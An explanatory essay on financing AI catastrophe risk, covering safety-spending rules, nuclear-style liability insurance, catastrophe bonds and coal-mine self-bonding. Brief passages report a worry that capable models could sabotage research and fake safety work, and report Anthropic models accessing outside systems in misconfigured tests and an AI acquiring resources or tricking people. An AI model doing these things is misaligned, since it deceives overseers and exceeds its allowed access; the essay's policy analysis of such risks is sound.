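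A developer's ratio could also rise without the developer deciding to put more effort into safety. At Anthropic, safety accounted for about 12 percent of the compute used for research carried out by AI, twice safety's share of all research compute. Suppose AI carries out a quarter of a developer's research, measured by compute, and safety accounts for 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest. Safety's overall share is then 6 percent. If AI comes to carry out half of the research and nothing else changes, that share rises to 8 percent.

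Requiring a constant share of spending on safety would not guarantee that safety research keeps up, because capability research gets cheaper too. If agents make capability research ten times as productive and safety research only three times, a developer that keeps spending a third of its budget on safety will still see its safety research fall behind.

AI Futures Project also worries that sufficiently capable models could sabotage AI research and train their successors to share their goals. If such a model pretended to do safety research, the compute it used would still count towards the developer's minimum.

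## Compulsory liability insurance and the nuclear precedent

A rule on safety spending sets aside no money for victims if the research fails. Compulsory liability insurance would give them a claim on an insurer's money as well as the developer's. The developer would pay an annual premium, and the insurer would pay any damages the developer owed, up to the policy limit. The insurer's capital would absorb the loss, much as shareholders' capital absorbs a bank's losses on bad loans.

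The premium resembles a risk weight, because a developer with riskier models should pay more for the same cover. But a bank that estimates its own risk can hold less capital when its estimates are too low, while an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on average.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, since somebody else now pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage to outsiders, and a precaution costing $10 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The precaution reduces expected damage by $20 million, so it is worthwhile for society. Whether the developer takes it depends on who would pay for the damage:

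| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owns more than $2 billion, uninsured | $20m | Yes |
| Owns $200 million, uninsured | $2m | No |
| Insured, with a premium that reflects the precaution | $20m | Yes |
| Insured, with the same premium either way | $0 | No |

If the insurer can observe the precaution, insurance makes the poorer developer careful and leaves the richer one as careful as before, but otherwise it makes the richer developer careless. Shavell's comparison of insurance with minimum assets also depended on whether insurers can observe precautions. The largest developers could now pay $2 billion themselves, so compulsory insurance would make them more careful only if insurers took the risk more seriously than the developers do.

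### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The United States has required insurance for a dangerous new technology before. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accident data for estimating the risk. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor owners to carry liability insurance and capped the damages they could owe.

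The act channels liability to the owners, who must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the owner or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, which the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, owners must also waive most of their legal defences. This comes close to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. But regulators decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not severe enough to trigger this waiver.

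The money comes in two layers. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this second layer only after an accident, not into a fund beforehand. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, set the maximum contribution at $95.8 million and adjusts it for inflation.

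Total cover = $500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion

A court can add a 5 percent surcharge to the contributions, which raises the total to about $16.3 billion. For an accident at one reactor, the act would divide the damages like this:

| Damage | Site's insurance | All reactor owners | Left for Congress | Cost per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3bn | $0.3bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5bn | $0.5bn | $4.5bn | $0 | $47m |
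| $50bn | $0.5bn | $15.8bn | $33.7bn | $166m |

Above the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more, but the act does not specify a source of funds. Victims might also have to wait for money from the second layer, because owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. At that rate, they could take nearly seven years to pay it in full.

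No American accident has reached the second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They had money ready for evacuated families by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and parents with young children leave the area. This shows that the first layer can pay quickly, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a much larger disaster. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

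Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The cap also weakens deterrence. In the $50 billion accident, the owner responsible would contribute $166 million for its reactor, the same as an owner across the country. The responsible owner would also lose the reactor, which gives it another reason to be careful, but an AI developer that damaged other people's computers might lose nothing comparable.

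### Why reactor owners watch each other

The equal contributions give reactor owners a reason to care about one another's safety, but owners of more dangerous reactors don't pay more. Premiums for the first layer vary more with risk. American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool that is the only provider of this cover, inspects the plants and adds surcharges for problems it finds. Trout reports that its ratings agree reasonably well with government safety reports and with the industry's own confidential safety index.

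The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the leading government-commissioned study had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging for insurance against rare disasters, although the insurers were pricing the risk of a machine that changed slowly, and a cap protected them from the largest losses.

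The owners also set up their own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its customers that covers damage to the plants themselves. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, explains that its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety lessons. The institute once told a company's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Nuclear companies also need a government licence and face government inspections, so their safety is not due to insurance alone.

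An AI version of the second layer would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one. If five developers had to provide $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, which would be easy for a company as rich as Anthropic and perhaps impossible for a small one. The developers might also have to pay just when a disaster had led customers or governments to stop using every developer's models.

### What Trout would require of AI developers

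Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should face strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. If the cap were more than the developer could pay alone, insurance would still make more money available to victims than the developer's bankruptcy would. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

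He argues in a 2025 article on regulation by insurance that buying insurance reduces harm when two conditions are met. Companies must already be taking too little care for reasons an insurer could correct, and the insurer must then do enough to outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages (moral hazard). His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably benefit if developers had to buy insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

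Like Shavell, he expects the most benefit where the victims are not the company's customers. He adds a second condition, that accidents be rare and severe, because companies soon learn from frequent ones. The developer most willing to build powerful AI quickly may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of the winner's curse. An insurer has less reason to share this optimism, since it collects only a limited premium if all goes well and must pay for the harm if there is an accident.

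Insurers can respond with inspections, lower premiums for safer customers, conditions on cover, and research of their own. One study of car insurance that Trout cites found strong evidence that insurance makes drivers less careful. In another, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so a company forced to accept monitoring might respond less.

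Trout then compares two ways to write the requirement:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses using their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Limit of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for attacks with biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure and similar disasters |
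| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only highly rated insurers, and none owned by a single developer |

He expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers in a new market, charge too little, and learn the true risk only as claims came in. They would have too many small customers to afford examining each one closely. They would also exclude catastrophes, the risks for which developers' behavior most needs correcting. Under the narrow version, a single claim could cost an insurer $2 billion, so it would have to study the risk before selling the policy.

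But ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell it. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that the market would fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 to $50 million a year. The premium for the same amount at a nuclear site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An insurer charging the nuclear price breaks even before expenses if it pays out in full about once in 450 years, compared with once in ten years at a 10 percent premium.

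Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual like the nuclear one. It would return any surplus to its members, fund safety research that they all need, and borrow their engineers to assess risk. If the developers refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool, which would charge higher premiums.

### Insurance from a company the developer owns

A pure captive is an insurance company that covers only its parent. Many large companies use one to avoid paying an outside insurer's profit margin and to buy coverage directly from reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives.

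If an AI developer paid $100 million a year to its captive insurer, the money would stay within the group. After a $2 billion accident, the captive would pay from its reserves and then from whatever its parent gave it. Without reinsurance, the victims would have no claim on anyone else's money. The captive would therefore work much like the locked account in Chatwell's proposal. The developer would also control the company that estimated its risk, much as a bank controls its internal models.

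Trout would not let a pure captive satisfy the requirement, because it would have little reason to correct its parent's optimism or to pay for research that helped rivals. He also warns that if the richest developers could insure themselves, smaller ones might find no insurer willing to cover them and have to leave the market. A regulator might still accept a captive that passed most of the risk to independent reinsurers, since they would then be judging the risk themselves and putting their own money behind it.

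### What happened in cyber insurance

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff make the opposing case in a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI through liability and insurance. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. As Trout reports their argument, insurers have struggled to tell which companies have good security, and they base premiums largely on facts that are easy to check, such as size and industry. If they did the same for AI, two developers with the same revenue would pay similar premiums even if one had much better safeguards. In the earlier example, neither would then have much reason to pay $10 million for the precaution.

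Trout accepts much of this but thinks crude premiums would still help. A developer that paid more for every extra model or customer might grow more slowly, even if it took no more care with each one. An insurer can also require a specific precaution as a condition of cover without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk. Cyber insurers, for instance, now often require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password.

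He also points out that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the global WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused roughly $3 billion of insured losses, yet insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he blames on the pandemic. This record shows that insurers can protect their own finances, partly by excluding the worst losses, but not that they charge careful customers less than careless ones, as they would have to for premiums to work as risk weights.

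Schwarcz and Wolff also describe how insurers can make breaches harder to prevent. After a breach, an insurer may hire lawyers who keep damaging findings out of view, which reduces what the customer owes but makes it harder to prevent the next one. Trout's answer is strict liability, because a developer gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness if it has to pay whether or not it was careless. The developer would still gain by hiding evidence that its model caused the harm, which could be easy after a cyberattack, when it may have the only records of what the model did.

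Abraham and Schwarcz identified a different weakness in their 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million helping a developer cut its expected losses from $40 million to $20 million. A rival that spent nothing can offer the developer cover for $21 million and take the customer. Knowing this, the first insurer may never offer the help. A mutual or a single pool avoids this problem because it has no rival, and Trout notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals have been better at preventing losses. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the broad requirement, while Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about measuring a company's risk apply to both.

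### The market in late 2026

In 2026, developers could not have bought the cover Trout describes. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, reported that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, or 2.5 percent of Trout's $2 billion. The head of Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks, said that the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sold it.

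Anthropic similarly warned investors in its registration statement, quoted by the National Law Review, that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company had a legal reason to lean toward overstating its risks, because investors can sue over dangers it fails to disclose, but its warning agrees with what insurers say.

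Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A fault in a widely used model could instead lead to thousands of claims at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. An insurer with a thousand customers might therefore have only three main risks.

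Many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI, and Aon estimates that this silent cover accounts for more than 90 percent of insured AI risk. Insurers have begun to remove it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published two optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation, while the other removes cover only for claims such as defamation. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

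These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they also show how fast cover could disappear after a disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. The price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. If the law required AI developers to have insurance, a similar withdrawal would stop their work. Insurers would be deciding on commercial grounds when AI development stopped, though some people might welcome the halt.

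The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 for frontier developers require safety plans and incident reports but not insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also leaves compulsory insurance out of its main recommendations to governments, which include requiring reports of severe incidents and pushing insurers to state clearly whether a policy covers AI. It predicts that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards.

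### Could a developer get too low an estimate from an insurer?

A bank can use its own model to produce a low risk estimate, but a developer needs an insurer to accept the estimate. The developer can still shop around. Suppose a $2 billion loss has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, and three insurers estimate the chance at 2, 4 and 6 percent. If each charges the loss it expects, the premiums are $40 million, $80 million and $120 million. The developer will choose the $40 million policy, so the insurer that underestimates the risk gets the business even if all three made their estimates honestly.

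The mistake might not show for years. With a 4 percent annual risk, the insurer has an 82 percent chance of getting through five years without a claim. By then it would have collected $200 million, and its rivals might have cut their prices to win back customers. When the loss came, the insurer would owe ten times what it had collected, and victims would depend on its other capital. The high premiums Trout heard about suggest that insurers are cautious about AI for now, but cyber insurers have cut prices before when competing for business.

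More data might not solve the problem. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from much weaker systems. Trout and colleagues suggest using safety tests instead of claims data. But developers know more about the tests than insurers do. A developer could improve its score, and so lower its premium, without making its model safer in use.

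A mutual would remove the competition between insurers, and its members would have good reason to check one another. Suppose five developers own equal shares, and one uses a test that understates its risk to reduce its contribution by $50 million. The other four would bear $40 million of the expected shortfall, and they have engineers who could recognise a misleading test. But all five would gain if the mutual underestimated everyone's risk, because each would pay less now, and the public would bear any damage the mutual could not cover. Trout's requirement for a high financial strength rating would help, since an outside agency would judge whether the mutual had enough capital, though the agency would have to estimate the risks from the same poor data.

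An insurer also doesn't have to worry about losses above its policy limit. With a limit of $2 billion, it pays the same for a $2 billion accident as for a $200 billion one, so it would gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the larger accident to the smaller. Trout hopes that the same precautions prevent both, but where they don't, someone other than the insurer has to charge for the larger risk.

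### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already insure some risks that private companies will not. After the 2001 attacks, the American government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. It has also indemnified nuclear operators against certain damages in return for a fee. Some in the insurance industry now want similar protection for AI. A government likely to rescue victims or a vital industry anyway could at least charge for that protection in advance.

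*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a scheme of this kind. A developer would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover damages too large for private insurers. Nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on their plants' maximum power, so an owner could not lower the fee by running a plant more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to reflect risk instead. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and a training run had a 0.2 percent chance of causing it, the fee would be about $1 billion.

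The probability would come from regular surveys of experts, including people at the developers. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it proves more common than people predicted:

Information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

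Suppose the survey asks whether the risk exceeds 0.1 percent. Experts predict on average that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Those who said yes score ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47, and those who said no score ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22. A further payment rewards accurate predictions. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. Each person therefore expects to score best by answering honestly, provided that most other people do too.

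A developer would still gain by understating its own risk. If its $1 billion fee were proportional to the average of 100 estimates, all 0.2 percent, changing its own estimate to zero would save it $10 million. The government could pay developers more than that for honest answers, or ignore a developer's answer when setting its fee, but ignoring it would give developers a reason to exaggerate their rivals' risks. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent, fine developers that coordinated their answers, and stop participants from surveying experts themselves shortly beforehand.

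Experts can answer honestly and still be wrong. The survey rewards answers that are more common than expected, and nobody can wait for enough disasters to check whether they are true. The choice of questions also matters. Trout's example question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a certain amount of compute. If the fee depended only on that answer, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one using the same compute, which is the mistake he finds in the nuclear fees. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which outside experts know less about.

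For a disaster that killed everyone, the fee would be purely a tax. Trout would spend the revenue on public purposes, including safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money according to a formula called quadratic financing:

Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

Each *c* is one developer's contribution. In the previous section, three developers could each save $50 million from a detection method that cost $100 million, but none would pay for it alone. Under this formula, each would need to contribute only $11.1 million, and the government would add the remaining $66.7 million. If one dropped out, the total would fall to $44 million and the project would fail, so each has a strong reason to pay. But the formula is easy to cheat. A single developer that gave $100 million would receive no public money, but if it split the same sum equally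 among four companies that appeared independent, the government would add $300 million.

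## Catastrophe bonds and other security posted in advance

An insurer can fail, and when a mutual collects from its members after a disaster, some of them may be unable to pay. Victims are more likely to be compensated if somebody has already set aside money that the developer's other creditors cannot claim.

Suppose a developer goes bankrupt with $1 billion left. It owes $2 billion to victims and $8 billion to other creditors of equal rank, so everyone gets a tenth of what they are owed and the victims share $200 million. If investors had earlier placed $500 million with a trustee for the victims, the victims would receive all of it. They could still claim the other $1.5 billion from the developer, and their share of its remaining assets would bring their total to about $658 million.

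If the developer had put up the $500 million itself, its owners would lose the money in a disaster, much as a bank's shareholders lose their capital. When investors put it up, the owners lose nothing at that point, so any deterrence has to come from what the developer pays the investors beforehand.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers and governments use catastrophe bonds to raise such money, mostly for natural disasters. In 2024 Jamaica obtained $150 million of hurricane cover through a bond issued by the World Bank. According to Artemis, a news site that covers these bonds, the terms divided the island and its surroundings into 19 areas, and the bond would pay out only if a hurricane passed through one of them with a central pressure below a set level. Hurricane Melissa did so in October 2025, and on 7 November the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full amount.

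Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed similar bonds for frontier developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Weil is a law professor who studies liability for AI catastrophes. Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risks, so he might gain business if the idea caught on.

Under this proposal, a separate company would sell the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the issuing company would pay out some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond ended. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

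Reti and Weil calculate the coupon like this:

Coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

One estimate assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, equivalent to a total loss once in 50 years. It also assumes a risk multiple of 4 to 6, compared with roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds, because investors understand AI risk less well. The coupon would then be between 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would pay the coupon on about $357 million of cover at 14 percent, or $500 million at 10 percent.

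These inputs are guesses. The $10 million is what Reti and Weil think a developer might accept, given that it already spends far more on safety. Bond investors usually define the multiple differently, as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss. On that definition, multiples of 4 to 6 would give coupons of 8 to 12 percent and cover of $417 million to $625 million. The expected loss matters more, because raising it from 2 to 4 percent would double the coupon and halve the cover under Reti and Weil's formula.

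Even $500 million would cover only 2.5 percent of the $20 billion loss that Trout considers. Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could reach $3 to $5 billion within years. Developers could afford more cover than that. A company with $60 billion of yearly revenue takes in $10 million in about an hour and a half. If five such companies split the cost of $20 billion of cover at 14 percent, each would pay $560 million a year.

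Investors may be harder to find. An insurer can sell many policies against the same capital because it does not expect all its customers to claim at once, but a bond must hold a dollar for every dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues say this is why catastrophe bonds are expensive, and note that the bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Reti and Weil's coupon of 10 to 14 percent is also higher than the 6 to 10 percent insurers mentioned to Trout for AI policies.

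### A utility's bond for the harm it caused

In August 2018, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) arranged a bond that resembled the AI proposal more closely than Jamaica's did. It was the first catastrophe bond to cover a company's liability to other people, according to Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)*. It would provide $200 million if PG&E's equipment started wildfires and the damages exceeded $1.25 billion. The modelled expected loss was 1.01 percent a year, and investors demanded a coupon of 7.5 percent.

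In November 2018 the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise. State investigators blamed PG&E's power lines the following May, and Artemis reported that catastrophe bond investors expected to lose their entire investment.

On top of the coupon, PG&E had to pay the firms that arranged the bond. Artemis' *PG&E’s wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium* puts the total at $26.8 million a year, or 13.4 percent of the cover. If such costs added the same proportion to the AI coupons, $50 million a year would support only $200 million to $280 million of cover. That estimate may be too low, since PG&E's money passed through two insurance companies before reaching the bond.

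PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 with an estimated $30 billion of fire liability, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The bond covered less than 1 percent of that. As part of the settlement, PG&E put an initial $5.4 billion and 22.19 percent of its shares into a trust for victims, as CBS News' *PG&E Exits Bankruptcy, Pays $5 Billion Into Wildfire Fund* reports. PG&E paid insurers and local governments entirely in cash, but the victims' compensation depended partly on PG&E's share price. The Fire Victim Trust reported totals of $19.57 billion and $13.96 billion at the end of October 2026. If these are the amounts awarded and paid, as they appear to be, victims had received about 71 percent of their awards.

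The bond was also designed to reimburse PG&E, not to pay victims directly. A similar bond for an AI developer could send money to the developer after it had gone bankrupt and leave victims competing with other creditors for it. Naming a victims' trust as the recipient would avoid this.

### What would release the money

Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. A bond could pay after a court awarded damages, after a measurable event, or once AI had caused a certain amount of loss across the industry.

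They describe a court award as an accurate but slow trigger for payment. If a bond lasts three years and the lawsuit lasts five, the bond's terms have to keep the investors' money locked up until the case ends. A developer that settled out of court might also get nothing from the bond, which would give it a reason to keep fighting the victims. And a court might blame the criminals who used a model rather than the developer.

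Even the cause of a wildfire can be disputed. Investigators initially cleared PG&E of starting the 2017 Tubbs Fire, but the trust for PG&E's fire victims covers the group of fires that included Tubbs. A cyberattack may leave no evidence of its cause comparable to a broken power line.

A bond that pays when a measured event occurs can release money much faster, but the measurement may not match the damage. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, and the prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the country's catastrophe bond narrowly missed paying anything because the storm's air pressure was not low enough. Investors in catastrophe bonds were earning an average return of about 15 percent at the time, according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win*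 (2024).

Reti and Weil's example of a measurable AI event is a system gaining access, on its own, to resources above a certain threshold. A bond with this trigger could pay out when it should not. Anthropic's models gained access to outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, which might have met a loosely written condition without causing anything like $500 million of damage. A tighter condition could miss real disasters. One reader of the article asked what would happen if an AI controlled money held in a person's name, or tricked a person into helping it.

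Measurements of an AI event would also be easier to dispute. Weather agencies measure a hurricane's pressure, and neither Jamaica nor the investors can change the readings. After an AI event, the developer may hold the only records, and it could interpret them in its own favor if it wanted the payout. Similarly, Artemis wrote about PG&E's bond that measuring instruments can record when and where a fire burns but cannot easily establish who is liable for it.

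Reti and Weil suggest combining the two triggers. A measured event would move the money into escrow, and a court would later confirm that the developer was liable. This would stop investors from withdrawing the money when the bond expired, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

An industry-wide trigger would remove the need to prove which developer was responsible, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. The threshold could also produce arbitrary results. If a bond paid only once losses passed $5 billion, the victims of a single $4.9 billion accident would receive nothing from it. A careful developer would also pay for the risk its careless rivals created. Reti and Weil acknowledge this problem and hope to reduce it by charging riskier developers a higher coupon.

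### The Catastrophic Risk Index

The proposed Catastrophic Risk Index would be a standard rating of each developer's safety practices. The bond's coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on this rating, so the index would do the same job as a bank's risk weights.

Suppose the best-rated developer pays 10 percent of its cover each year and the worst-rated pays 14 percent. On $100 million of cover, which would cost about $10 million a year at the lower rate, the difference is $4 million, too little to persuade a developer to adopt a $10 million precaution. On $2 billion of cover, the difference would be $80 million, which would pay for the precaution but would also make a lenient rating worth a lot of money.

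Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could compile the index from the work of existing evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They do not say who would pay for the ratings. If the developers owned the consortium, they would in effect be rating themselves.

The index has been compared to credit ratings, which have a mixed record. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Lenient standards were one cause, but the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

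Companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings proved much more reliable than the ratings of mortgage securities. The agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults, and no single company accounted for much of their income. Mortgage securities were newer, and a few large banks brought the agencies much of that business. An AI index would have even fewer customers and less data.

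A public body could reduce the conflict of interest by setting the fees and assigning raters to developers. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar arrangement for complex securities, but the final law required a study first, and regulators never adopted it.

Investors would provide another check. Like insurers, they lose money if they underestimate the risk, so they would have a reason to question a favourable rating or demand a higher base rate. Buyers of mortgage securities had the same reason before 2008, but many relied on the ratings anyway. Trout and colleagues doubt that a bond market would reveal much about AI risk, because developers know so much more than investors. They conclude that the bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits. Weil contributed to their report, although contributors did not have to endorse all of it.

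For the same reason, a failed bond sale would be hard to interpret. Reti and Weil write that it could mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because the trigger was vague or because they already owned too many AI shares.

### Losses that arrive with a stock market fall

Many investors buy catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. But an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. This would affect most large investors, because the top AI-related companies accounted for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns after ChatGPT's launch, according to an estimate that Trout and colleagues cite.

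Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Suppose an investor has $100 million in an AI bond with a 12 percent coupon and expects a catastrophe to cut AI share prices by 30 percent. To cover a total loss, the investor would have to sell $333 million of borrowed AI shares. If AI shares rose 10 percent in a normal year, the investor would lose $33 million on that bet, nearly three times the coupon. A smaller bet would cost less but leave part of the loss uncovered. Investors who already wanted to bet against AI shares might find the combination attractive, but others would probably ask for a higher coupon.

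The collateral behind the bond also has to hold its value in a crisis. In 2008 four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble because Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that had guaranteed the returns on their collateral, collapsed. For an AI bond, government debt would be much safer collateral than anything tied to the developers' own finances.

### Coal mines and promises without security

American coal companies have had to post security for decades. Under a 1977 law, a company must restore the land it mines. Before it starts, it must provide enough security for the government to finish the job if the company does not. In 2017 regulators held about $10.2 billion of this security, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the auditors of the US Congress:

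| Type | Who stands behind it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | An outside company, which pays or restores the land itself | $7.8bn |
| Collateral bond | Cash, securities, property or a bank's letter of credit | $1.2bn |
| Self-bond | The mining company's own promise | $1.2bn |

The outside security had a mixed record. Mining companies forfeited more than 450 pieces of security between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough. These figures exclude states' pooled schemes, in which each company may post less than the full cost.

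Some of the shortfalls came from pollution that regulators had assumed would not happen. Regulators may not approve a mine if they expect it to pollute water for a long time, so the initial security does not include the cost of treating such pollution. A regulator that licensed only AI models it considered safe could make the same mistake by setting the security as if its judgment could not be wrong.

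It is also hard to collect more security from a company in trouble. In 2014 Utah's regulator asked for an extra $195,000 for a mine whose owner had stopped work in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The owner never provided it.

Self-bonding let financially strong companies avoid posting security. To qualify, a company needed a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. It also needed a history of solvency, and its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the country. State regulators often did not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere, so they could not easily check that limit.

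Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal companies, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, while WORC's *Now is the time to end self bonding*, from a campaign group, gives $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings.

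In Wyoming, the companies offered the state much smaller sums while they reorganised, according to a presentation from the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University:

| Company | Cleanup liabilities | Amount promised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411m | $67m | 16% |
| Arch | $486m | $75m | 15% |
| Peabody | $790m | $127m | 16% |

The $61 million that GAO reports for Alpha was a claim with priority over other creditors, so it would have helped only if the company had enough left to pay it.

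In 2015 Wyoming ordered Alpha to replace its self-bond, but the company went bankrupt before doing so. The state then let it continue mining without valid security, because a working mine could at least earn money for the cleanup. Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

Companies had also found a way around the financial test. Arch had not met it since 2012 but still qualified through a subsidiary, according to Audubon's *Here's the Ugly Mess Coal's Decline Could Leave Behind*. In February 2015 the federal mining regulator defended this practice as fully legal. Arch and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

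Taxpayers do not seem to have paid for these self-bonds. By October 2017 all three companies had completed their reorganisation plans, and each had replaced its self-bonds or was expected to. But this depended on the companies surviving, because the self-bond of a company that closed would have been an ordinary claim in bankruptcy. GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding, as the federal government had already done in 2001 for mines that produce metals such as gold and copper.

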